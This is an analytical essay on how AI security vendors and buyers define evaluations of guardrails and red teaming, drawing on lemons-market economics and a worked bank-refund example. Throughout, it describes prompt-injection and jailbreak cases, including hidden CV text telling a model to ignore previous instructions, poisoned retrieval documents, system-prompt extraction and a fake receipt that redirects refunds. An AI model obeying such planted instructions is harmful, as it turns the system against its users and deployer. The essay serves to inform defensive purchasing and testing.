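# Information Asymmetry Between AI Security Vendors and Buyers: Who Defines a Good Evaluation

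## What AI security vendors sell and what buyers cannot see

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a sale knows more than the other about the quality of the goods. Economists analysed the problem in markets for used cars and insurance, and security researchers later applied their analysis to firewalls and antivirus software. The same problem exists between AI security vendors, which sell products and services that protect AI systems or test them by attacking them, and their buyers. These buyers are mostly organisations that deploy AI models they did not build, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a recruitment firm whose software reads applications. Before paying, a buyer needs an evaluation, such as a test, report or certificate, to tell good products from poor ones. Whoever designs the evaluation chooses the attacks, the metric and the pass mark. Those choices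 can determine which product scores best, and the party best equipped to make them is often a vendor.

### Guardrails and red teaming

A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In a chatbot, the user's message usually goes first to the guardrail, often a small model of its own, which returns a score. The application refuses messages that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the large language model (LLM) that writes the reply. A second check can screen the reply before the user sees it, and if the system can send emails or query a database, a third can inspect each action before it happens. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

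Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Human testers try one approach after another and follow up on those that partly work. Automated red teaming uses software that replays stored attacks or has another language model write new ones. Either way, a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides which attempts succeeded, and the buyer receives a report on the weaknesses. Some vendors sell both red teaming and guardrails, so their report also promotes their guardrail.

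Jailbreaks and prompt injection are the attacks that buyers hear most about. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a developer might tell an AI homework tutor never to give out finished answers, but a pupil could get them by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI system treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, gives the standard example. A recruiter uses a model to assess whether CVs meet the requirements for a job. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does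 so. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim, and the attacker has no direct access to the system.

### Why no product can promise full protection

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised" queries, which fix in advance which part is the command and which part is data, so the database cannot confuse the two whatever the attacker types. An LLM has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train the model to give priority to instructions, mark the untrusted passages, or run a detector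 over them, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data.

He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases. A rule against "ignore previous instructions" stops that wording, but an attacker can phrase the same request in endless other ways. He warns buyers about commercial products: "Beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection." He advises them to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk, and to expect some risk to remain. He has more trust in ordinary code that limits what the system can do. While an assistant is reading a stranger's email, for example, it should have no more privileges than the stranger has. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a bad use for an LLM.

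David C bases this argument on how the models work, without product tests, and he hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). He writes only about prompt injection, but his point about rephrasing seems to apply to jailbreak filters too, since jailbreaks can also be paraphrased endlessly.

If he is right, an honest vendor can sell only a reduction in risk, and somebody must measure how large it is. Buyers cannot judge this well from daily experience. They notice false alarms because staff and customers complain when the guardrail blocks a harmless request, but a missed attack may leave no trace that anyone recognises. After a quiet month, the buyer cannot tell whether the guardrail worked, nobody attacked, or an attack got through. Red teaming has the same problem, since a short list of findings can mean either that the system is strong or that the tester was lazy.

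### The market for lemons

An example with invented figures shows how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality, even if no vendor lies. Half the guardrails on sale are good, and each costs its vendor $80,000 to supply and is worth $100,000 to a buyer. The other half are bad, and each costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, at different prices, and every sale would create some value. Because buyers can't, they get on average ($100,000 + $20,000) / 2 = $60,000 worth of protection and will pay no more than that. At $60,000 a good vendor loses $20,000 on each sale, so the good vendors leave. Once buyers learn that only bad products remain, they offer at most $20,000, and the bad vendors still make a profit.

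All the good products would leave the market even if they made up two-thirds of it. If a share *q* of the products is good, the average product is worth 100,000*q* + 20,000(1 − *q*) dollars, which reaches the $80,000 a good vendor needs only when *q* is at least 0.75.

This argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), where the lemons are bad used cars. Owners learn their cars' faults by driving them, but buyers don't know those faults, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. The paper's formal version has a continuous range of quality and a worse outcome than its two-type example. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which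 is less than the price. Nobody trades at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

Economists call this mechanism adverse selection. In insurance, for example, healthy people drop out as the premium rises and the insurer keeps the sick. Adverse selection affects who stays in the market before the sale. Moral hazard arises afterwards, when one party cannot observe the other's effort or does not bear the losses from its own carelessness. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and proving the bank wrong was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.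 A guardrail vendor with a signed contract is in a similar position, because it can let its filter fall behind the newest attacks while the buyer bears the loss from any it misses.

Akerlof's car owner eventually learns the car's quality, but buyers of some goods never do. Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it, to use examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the category of credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. Repairs are a familiar example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who has paid for a repair and still worries that the expert charged for work that wasn't done, or did work that wasn't needed.

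Buyers discover a guardrail's false alarms by using it, but they may never learn which attacks it missed, which makes it partly a credence good. Red teaming is more like a mechanic's work, because the seller also tells the customer what is wrong. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) finds a strong incentive to cheat in such markets, but it also finds that experts stay honest under some conditions, because customers can sometimes infer the seller's incentives from prices and market shares. Similarly, a buyer of red teaming who knows that the vendor earns most of its money from guardrails has learned something about the vendor's incentives.

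### How the argument reached security

Anderson's 2001 paper also brought the lemons argument into computer security. His example was a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where the price starts at $2,000 and falls to $1,000, with no good cars left on sale. He offered this as one reason bad security products tend to drive out good ones, even in competitive markets. In a later survey of the field, Anderson and Moore concluded that nobody pays developers for the effort of improving security, because most users cannot tell good security from bad.

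Anderson added that, unlike Akerlof's car buyer, the manager who picks a security product is often not the one who suffers when it fails. Managers knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers because nobody gets fired for that.

The usual remedy is an evaluation scheme, and Anderson's prediction about it depends on who pays. Under the Orange Book, the American government's old criteria for secure computers, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. European and then international schemes made vendors pay, which gave them a motive to look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme, the Common Criteria, and found it satisfactory in none of them. One would expect a scheme to look bad in disputed cases, so these are weak evidence of how often it fails, but his argument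 about incentives does not depend on them.

The guardrail example shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose buyers will pay $100,000 for a guardrail with a certificate and $20,000 for one without. The certificate is then worth $20,000 per sale to a good vendor, who could not sell without it. It is worth $80,000 per sale to a bad vendor, because it raises the price by that much while the cost of supply stays at $10,000. The bad vendor therefore has more to gain from a soft test. A test separates the two only if passing it costs a good vendor less than $20,000 per sale and would cost a bad one more than $80,000.

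Schneier (2007) brought the argument to a wider audience in *A Security Market for Lemons*, using the example of a USB memory stick called Secustick. Its makers claimed that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that the French intelligence service had approved it. The website Tweakers.net took one apart and found that it had no self-destruct feature, did not encrypt its data, and had a password check that anyone could bypass. Secustick seems to have gone off sale afterwards, and Schneier takes this as proof that an independent expert can expose a lemon.

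Schneier also thinks the case was exceptional. The stick was simple, whereas a firewall is hard to test well, and the vendor has a new version out by the time a laboratory has finished. Reviewers therefore measure what is easy to count, such as packets per second for firewalls and the number of attack signatures for intrusion detectors. He recalls that more than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the winners were easy to set up and did not annoy their users. The same pressure would favour a guardrail with few false alarms, whether or not it caught anything. Schneier was writing from experience and did not collect data, but this is the pattern one would expect when buyers can tell whether a product is annoying but not whether it protects them.

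A mailing-list post by Leichter (2007), *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quotes an objection to comparing security products with used cars, which is that each used car is unique and security products mostly are not. The objection is partly right. Copies of one program are identical, so a single competent test could inform every buyer, as the Secustick test did. But it applies less to guardrails than to memory sticks, because vendors can retrain guardrails at any time and a guardrail's false alarms depend on what a particular buyer's users write. A result from January at a bank may not hold in June at a hospital.

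Akerlof's model assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Ian Grigg (2008) argues that security vendors do not, and that it is a logical mistake to infer from the buyer's ignorance that the seller is well informed. He first describes a rational purchase. If an incident costs *C* and happens with probability *p*, a product that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* has a benefit of *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). For a $1 million incident with a 10% chance of happening in a given year, a guardrail that halves the chance and leaves the cost unchanged is worth $50,000 a year, and one that reduces the chance by a tenth is worth $10,000. This calculation requires *S* and *s*, which according to Grigg neither vendors nor buyers can supply.

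Security is hard to test because attackers look for whatever gap the last test missed. A buyer can kick a gate to see if it holds. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but would have to hire a competent, honest and typical burglar to learn whether it prevents burglaries, and even that burglar would not find every gap. Grigg sorts markets by what buyers and sellers know. In a market for "lemons" the seller knows more than the buyer, while in a market for "limes", such as insurance, the buyer knows the risk better than the company does.

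| | Buyer knows the quality | Buyer does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller knows** | efficient market | lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not** | limes (insurance) | silver bullets (security) |

In software slang, a silver bullet is a product that people promote as effective without rational grounds. Grigg argues that buyers in a market for silver bullets stop choosing products for their security. In his account, a breach harms a firm more through bad publicity than through direct losses, and competitors are quick to blame the firm, so the safest purchase is whatever everyone else has. These common purchases become known as "best practices", and a firm that departs from them, even for something better, takes the blame if anything goes wrong.

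The two accounts imply different purposes for testing. If vendors know how well their products work, as Akerlof's argument requires, a test mainly gives buyers that knowledge, and a vendor with a good product should welcome a hard test. Disclosure or a guarantee might work as well, because a guarantee costs least for a seller who knows the product is sound. If vendors do not know, they have nothing to disclose, and a test must produce knowledge that neither side has. A standard test then soon becomes outdated, since attackers learn to work outside it while buyers keep it as one more best practice.

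Grigg admits that he has only anecdotes and knows of no study that tested either position. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) reports research by Forrester, for Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that buyers cannot tell how well their security works, but both sides already believed that, and the post concedes that the research does not show which side is right.

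Each account seems right about a different aspect of guardrails. There is a lemons problem because a vendor knows how its filter scored in its own tests and which customers have reported attacks that got through, and the buyer knows neither. But neither of them knows what the next attacker will write, and if David C is right about paraphrase, they cannot learn it from any collection of past attacks.

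### What security buyers told Debate Security

For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (October 2020), independent consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people between April and September of that year. About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), and the rest included vendors, company chairs, testing bodies and government officials. Roughly 90% said that security technology did not work as well as it should and that this helped attackers succeed. One CISO told him, "We buy it, and then we cross our fingers."

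When describing how they buy, more than half of the CISOs brought up peer advice without prompting, 35% mentioned certification or standards, and only about 20% mentioned penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Only a couple spent more than $10,000 on such a test. A telecommunications CISO whose firm did test in depth put the cost of each detailed round at hundreds of thousands of dollars. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations never really investigate whether a tool does its job and that 1% test it fully, and several other interviewees found this about right. Hubback asks whether all those peers are relying on the 1%. This reliance on peers resembles the herding that Grigg describes.

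Hubback's study calls for some care because Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for his time. techUK's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020), a notice from the British technology trade body, credits the study's release to Debate Security and Garrison. Hubback discloses the funding, says that the sponsors helped with analysis and that he kept editorial control, and lists Garrison among the vendors that sell to both high-security government and private firms. His main recommendation, that private buyers demand independent assessment and move towards government standards of assurance, would benefit a vendor already selling to both. The recommendation may still be sound, and about two-thirds of the interviewees also proposed independent assessment.

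Hubback's interviews show what experienced buyers believe and how they say they purchase, but not how well any product works, because nobody tested one. He chose interviewees for their expertise, and the largest group worked in financial services, so the 90% figure cannot be generalized to all buyers. The evidence that information asymmetry causes the problem is weaker still, because Hubback suggested that explanation himself after the open questions. Everyone who saw a problem agreed with it, but people often accept a reasonable diagnosis when someone offers it. The study also covers conventional security products and predates the sale of chatbot guardrails on any scale.

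Hubback's best-supported finding is about definitions, because it rests directly on what interviewees said and needs no theory of markets. When he asked how organisations evaluate efficacy, none of the interviewees referred to a common definition, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to collect their thoughts. He then proposed a four-part definition, with which he says participants broadly agreed. Capability is how well a product does its stated security job when the buyer has installed it properly. Practicality is how easily an organisation can install, run and maintain it. Quality is how well the vendor has designed and built it, so that it adds no vulnerabilities of its own. Provenance is the risk that comes with the vendor and its suppliers.

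The four parts apply to a guardrail with little adjustment. Capability covers the attacks it catches, and practicality covers false alarms and the delay it adds to each reply. For quality, a buyer would ask whether an attacker can persuade the guardrail itself to let an attack through, since many guardrails are language models too. For provenance, the buyer would ask who trained it and where the users' messages go. A vendor that supplies only a detection rate, the share of attacks its guardrail flags, has answered part of the capability question and none of the others.

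## Deciding what is to be tested

A detection rate covers only the attacks included in the test. Before a buyer or vendor measures anything, one of them has to write a threat model, which states who attacks the system, with what access and effort, and what harm counts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advise red teams to start there, because the threat model determines which tests are "fair game" and which outcomes count as failures. They compare red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker. If it prepares for the wrong threat, the vault stays shut during the test and the bank believes it is safer than it is.

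Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much such choices change a result. They took instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five models, with the same attack method and judge throughout. Changing the kind of harm typically multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17%, which was about the average, to roughly 20% and 21% respectively.

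The level of detail in the instructions also affected the results. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they called for steps to make the poison ricin. A tester who used only the ricin instructions would have reported well under half the failure rate found with the general ones.

These effects are modest, and three kinds of harm and five models are a small sample for estimating a typical shift. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes, and no human testers took part. But the experiment varied only the wording of a request for harmful text. Commercial scopes can differ much more, because a vendor can leave out a whole type of attack, and then the buyer gets no success rate for it.

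### The choices in a threat model

A tester can attack the model by itself or the whole application around it. CSET (2025), summing up a workshop with academics, officials and companies, reports that most exercises cover a single model in isolation. An application may also exchange data with a search engine or a customer database, and testing the model alone cannot find weaknesses in those connections. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team, which had attacked more than 100 of the company's products, tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems. A buyer who rents a model has even more reason to test the complete system, because the permissions and connections are the buyer's own and testing the model alone mostly repeats the developer's work.

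The next choice is between harmful text and harmful actions. CSET illustrates the difference with two threat models. An office assistant that can read and send email fails when it follows hidden instructions and sends company data to an attacker. A general chatbot fails when it gives false legal advice to someone who then acts on it, even though no attacker is involved. A judge who looks for offensive language would pass both systems, since both failures could occur without any.

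Attacks can also come from different places. Many tests enter attacks only through the chat window, as a hostile user would, and never include instructions hidden in a document, like those the job applicant used in David C's example. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center, which calls this indirect route one of the most common techniques in real incidents. It also cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which a handful of malicious documents in a large knowledge base produced the attacker's chosen result nearly 90% of the time.

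Effort matters because testers who are short of time tend to stay with what works. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, looked at six public exercises and found that testers with a time limit kept returning to topics where harmful output came easily, which could leave harder topics untested. The 2026 review, which covered 228 exercises and methods, found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the number of attack rounds and access to tools among the factors that can significantly change what a red team finds.

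A buyer can make these choices unknowingly by picking a tool. A CSET researcher examined 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. Some, such as Nvidia's Garak, which focuses on prompt injection, replay a fixed set of prompts. Garak is convenient to run, but tools of this type may be unable to hold a conversation or adjust to a defence. Others, such as AISI's Inspect, let a team define its own attacks, but the team must supply the data and write code. A buyer without available programmers therefore tends to adopt the tool builder's threat model.

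Finally, someone has to decide what counts as damage. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed an expert who tested a chatbot for a government body in China. The expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The test could show whether the chatbot avoided the terms, but it could not detect harms that the compilers had not thought of or did not object to.

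### What people mean by red teaming

The term "red team" gives a buyer little help in deciding what to test. The American military used it in the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour. In computer security it came to mean skilled attackers who try to get into a particular system. CSET reports that many people in AI use it for testers who try to make a model produce unwanted output, and that the testers at its workshop agreed that no best practices existed.

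A 2024 paper by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues is the standard early criticism of AI red teaming. President Biden's executive order on AI, which was rescinded in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing to find flaws, but did not specify who should test, for what, or what should happen to the findings. The six exercises the paper examined had goals ranging from particular national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general, and only half led to published examples of what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming was a useful umbrella term, but that presenting it as the answer to every regulatory concern came close to security theatre.

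Later work has sharpened the disagreement without settling it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats coverage as the main aim, so a good red team should survey everything harmful a system might do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a branch of the older security practice, in which the testers and the host organisation agree on the scope, threat model and legal limits before the work starts. AI red teams often skip this step. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets out how red teaming could produce statistical estimates, which requires a probabilistic threat model, roughly a statement of which attacks to expect and how often. In SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, Matt Honea, the security chief of the medical AI firm Hippocratic AI, complains that some people use "red teaming" to mean ordinary prompt testing. He would include physical access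 and attempts to deceive staff.

A buyer who orders "red teaming" could therefore get a break-in attempt, a survey of harms or an estimate of a failure rate. A break-in team may find one serious route to the customer database but never check for abusive replies, while a survey might test lightly for fifty kinds of harm and miss that route. The older security practice seems to best suit a buyer who worries about losses through a particular application, mainly because it lets the buyer help write the scope.

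### The sales cycle

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff, who ran the large prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt, describes how a vendor can profit from deciding what to test. In his account of a typical sale, which he calls "somewhat speculative", the security chief of a large company hears that prompt injection is a serious problem and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs an automated red-teaming tool against the company's models and shows that they will give customers bad advice or write hate speech. It then offers a guardrail that it claims catches almost every attack, and the alarmed security chief signs a large contract.

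Schulhoff objects that the demonstration always succeeds. Every current language model has jailbreaks, and he counts more than 2,000 automated attack systems, nearly all of which work against any model or defence. If the tool finds failures in every system, well protected or not, the buyer cannot learn from the report whether its own system is well protected. The 2026 experiment partly supports him, because its main attacker, a small, free model that runs on one graphics card, broke all five targets some of the time.

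But it did not break them equally often. Of the broadest attacks on autonomy, 26.6% succeeded against Mistral-Small, while 5.3% of the ricin attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the fact that failures occur, but can still learn something from a comparison on the same attacks. Schulhoff goes too far when he says that automated red teaming has no value for a company except in specific uses. CSET suggests also attacking a version without the guardrail and comparing the results, a simple control that a buyer could demand in any sales demonstration.

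Schulhoff also claims that in "99% of cases" a company need not worry about these attacks. A chatbot with no access to data or tools can only produce text that the user could get elsewhere. A chatbot that searches company documents is safe, he argues, if the company sets the reading permissions properly, and an agent that runs code is safe if it runs in isolation without outside data. The real danger comes from systems like an email assistant, which might read a malicious message and forward private mail to the attacker.

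Schulhoff gives no count to support the 99%. His argument holds up fairly well for the bare chatbot, if one agrees with him that false answers are a separate problem from security. It is weaker for document search, because PoisonedRAG exploits the ability to add documents, which reading permissions do not control. If a firm's assistant searches customer reviews or web pages, strangers can add text to what it reads. The figure would also shrink as companies let assistants take more actions, and he expects more damage as capable agents spread.

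He also has services to sell, and the essay advertises his paid courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming engagements. Its first piece of advice is to add an expert to the team or retrain existing staff, and it points to his course. Like the sales cycle he criticises, the essay presents a frightening problem and then a product. That does not make him wrong, and he warns companies off a purchase in 99% of cases, which seems unlikely to help him sell red teaming. In February 2026 he added a correction saying that he had misdescribed CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, and that the attack in his example does not work against it. This removes his main example of a permission-based defence failing.

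Vendors have an answer, though not one written in reply to Schulhoff. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) concedes that guardrails alone create a false sense of security. Companies that take this view propose layered defences. Microsoft, for example, advises isolating untrusted input, using fixed rules to block outgoing data, and keeping further defences behind those. On this view, a guardrail only needs to make attacks harder, and monitoring can catch some of those that get through.

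How much a second layer of defense helps depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets through both, and an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average. If they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and an attacker needs only about ten attempts. Two guardrails trained on similar collections of known jailbreaks probably miss many of the same attacks. A rule that blocks all email to outside addresses does not share their failures, because it applies regardless of how the attack is worded.

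The evidence is mixed on whether guardrails deter attackers or make attacks harder. Schulhoff reports that guardrails did not deter participants in his live challenges, even when they slowed them somewhat. But contestants lose nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a customer who sends a bank forty suspicious messages may lose their account. His result therefore applies better to an anonymous public chatbot than to a service with a login. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) is otherwise sceptical that testing can guarantee safety, but it cites some evidence that filters on a model's input and output can make jailbreaking harder.

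Schulhoff agrees that monitoring is useful. A month without incidents doesn't show whether anyone attacked, and a log of blocked attempts partly solves that problem, since it at least shows that someone did. Monitoring limits the damage only if a person reads the alerts in time to reverse something. The vendors' answer is a good defence of a whole set of controls, but not of the sale in Schulhoff's story, where the guardrail is the whole solution. A buyer can ask the vendor to show how much the guardrail adds once the permissions and fixed rules are in place.

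Some vendors make the same complaint about their rivals. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* criticizes firms that warn of poisoned training data when the customer only rents a model through an API and has no part in training it. Pelaseyed (2026), co-founder of the vendor Superagent, writes that most guardrails are generic and have little to do with what matters for the customer's own agent. Both vendors benefit if buyers distrust their competitors, but they are also well placed to know what their competitors sell.

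### What buyers and testers know

Professional bodies have surveyed security staff about their skills, but none of the surveys tested whether respondents can judge a guardrail. The largest, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), surveyed 16,029 people online in July and August 2025. AI was the most common skills need, named by 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. Another finding was that 21% blamed shortages on IT departments adopting new technology before the organisation has the skills to secure it. A quarter said their employers encourage staff to close the gap with free training from security vendors, so in some firms vendors are helping to teach their customers how to recognise a good product.

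"AI skills" is a broad term in this survey. When asked which AI skills matter most, 42% of respondents chose using AI to detect threats, and 35% chose defending AI models from attack. Only 22% were teaching themselves to audit the security of AI systems. The answers were self-reported, and ISC2 benefits from reports of a skills shortage because it sells certifications. *Cybersecurity staffing challenges persist with adaptability and soft skills in high demand* (2025), from ISACA, which also certifies professionals, reports that 40% of respondents had been involved in implementing AI, though this doesn't mean they were experts. Their most common use of AI in security operations was again threat detection.

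There is less evidence about the people who do the testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on 22 interviews instead of observing people at work, and gave as a reason that companies usually keep red teaming confidential. Ren et al. interviewed 17 people in China, most of them testers, and more than half had under a year's experience. Eleven said that red teaming came only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious flaw was expensive. Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. In Schulhoff's story, the sale begins with this kind of tool.

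Two of the interviewees worked for outside firms that test other companies' systems. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. The other said that managers ordered his team to stop after it got into a weather-prediction system through a flaw the defenders could not fix. Schulhoff describes vendors that gain from alarming results because they have a guardrail to sell. A contractor who wants to be hired again may instead gain from reassuring results, much like the evaluators in Anderson's account who asked few questions. Two testers are too few to show how common this is, and the study includes no interviews with clients about what they had ordered.

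### A bank assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose a bank deploys an assistant that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds. A vendor offers to test the assistant using the vendor's default scope, which covers offensive replies and leaks of the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model). A leak can be serious. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), system prompts often contain credentials as well as rules, and in 2023 attackers extracted the full prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. If the bank's prompt includes a rule that refunds under a certain amount need no review, fraudsters who read it learn how much to ask for.

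The bank's fraud department would write a different list, starting from how the bank could lose money or harm a customer. A customer might talk the assistant into a refund that the bank does not owe. A fraudster might send a customer a fake receipt with hidden instructions to pay the refund into the fraudster's account, and the customer might forward it to the assistant in good faith. The assistant might reveal someone else's transactions. A guardrail might block a worried customer who pastes in a scam message to ask whether it is genuine, because the message looks like an attack.

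| Failure | Vendor's default scope | Scope from the bank's losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant insults a customer, who posts a screenshot | finds it | misses it |
| Assistant leaks its system prompt | finds it | misses it, unless the bank lists credentials or refund limits |
| Customer talks it into a refund that the bank does not owe | misses it | finds it |
| Hidden text in a forwarded receipt redirects a refund | misses it | finds it |
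| Assistant reveals another customer's transactions | misses it | finds it |
| Guardrail blocks a customer who reports a scam | misses it | finds it |
| Assistant pays a refund twice by mistake | misses it | misses it, unless the bank includes errors without an attacker |

The choice of scope can also reverse a ranking of products. In a hypothetical example, fraudsters make 400 attempts a month to obtain a $150 refund, so the bank could lose $60,000 a month. Guardrail A blocks 95% of the attacks on the vendor's list but only 30% of the refund attacks. Guardrail B blocks 70% of the vendor's list and 60% of the refund attacks. A scores higher on the vendor's test, but the bank would lose $42,000 a month with A and $24,000 with B.

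Suppose the bank's engineers cap automatic refunds at $50 and send larger requests to an employee who catches the fraudulent ones. Without any guardrail, the bank loses at most 400 × $50 = $20,000, less than with either product alone, and adding B cuts the loss to $8,000. The fraudsters might respond with more attempts, so the bank would also need a limit per customer. A comparison of guardrails on the vendor's list would not include the cap, because it is a few lines of ordinary code of the kind that David C recommends.

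Scoping is partly what Grigg calls a market for limes, in which the buyer knows more than the seller. The vendor knows more about how attacks work, but the bank knows what a wrongful refund costs and which documents customers forward. The bank can sensibly list the losses and the vendor can propose attacks that could cause each one, with a written agreement before testing starts, as in conventional security work. Drawing on CSET's questions for choosing a tool, the bank should ask whether the tool can reach the whole assistant or only the model, whether it imitates the access a real fraudster would have, whether testers can adapt their attacks as they go, and whether customer data would pass through an outside service. The 2024 list of questions from Feffer and Sinha's group adds some that are easier to settle before the results are in, such as how much risk is acceptable and who has to fix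 what the testers find.

The vendor's default list is still worth running, since an automated tool can do it with little effort and an abusive reply can embarrass a bank. The bank should ask for those results separately, so that blocking many insults doesn't raise the score of a guardrail that lets refund fraud through.

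## What attack success rates and detection rates measure

Once the bank and the vendor have agreed on a list of attacks, the vendor runs them and reports a percentage. For a test of the whole assistant, this is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. For a guardrail alone, it is usually a detection rate. The two rates need not add up to 100%. If a guardrail misses 5% of attacks, the model behind it may refuse most of those, and some of the attacks the guardrail caught might never have worked. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, audited two public test sets by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track real harm. It therefore treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged, not harm prevented.

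### The quantity behind a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from a group at Microsoft Research, treats the attack success rate from a test as an estimate of the chance that an attack from a wider set will succeed. That chance has no definite meaning until the tester specifies the threat model, which the paper divides into three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as failures of the system. The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover everything else that affects the outcome, such as the attackers' access, their resources and the system's settings.

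A buyer can compare two rates only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The Microsoft group found that jailbreak researchers often make this kind of mistake.

An attack success rate can mislead when the requests in a test don't match the harm the test claims to cover. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to break providers' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any jailbreak. But one request was about how to use adult dating apps, and answering it would not break any reasonable reading of the policies. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chu's team reported its highest success rate, over 80%, on political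 activities. The Microsoft group reviewed the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

The same problem affects reports that break results down by type of harm. Suppose a vendor tells the bank that 40% of fraud attacks and 10% of hate-speech attacks succeeded. The bank can't conclude that its assistant is weaker on fraud, because the vendor may have written stronger fraud attacks than hate-speech attacks.

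This matters when somebody uses the rate to rank products or claim an improvement, but not when the bank only wants to find weaknesses. A tester who obtains one wrongful refund has proved that it can happen, and the bank should fix the cause whatever the success rate was.

### How many tries the attacker gets

A tester can raise an attack's success rate by making more attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. GCG adds a computed string of characters to each request, and Generation Exploitation changes only the settings that control how the model picks its words. The Microsoft group noticed that Huang's team had collected 392 answers to each request for its own method and counted the request as a success if the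 best one succeeded, but had collected only one answer per request for GCG.

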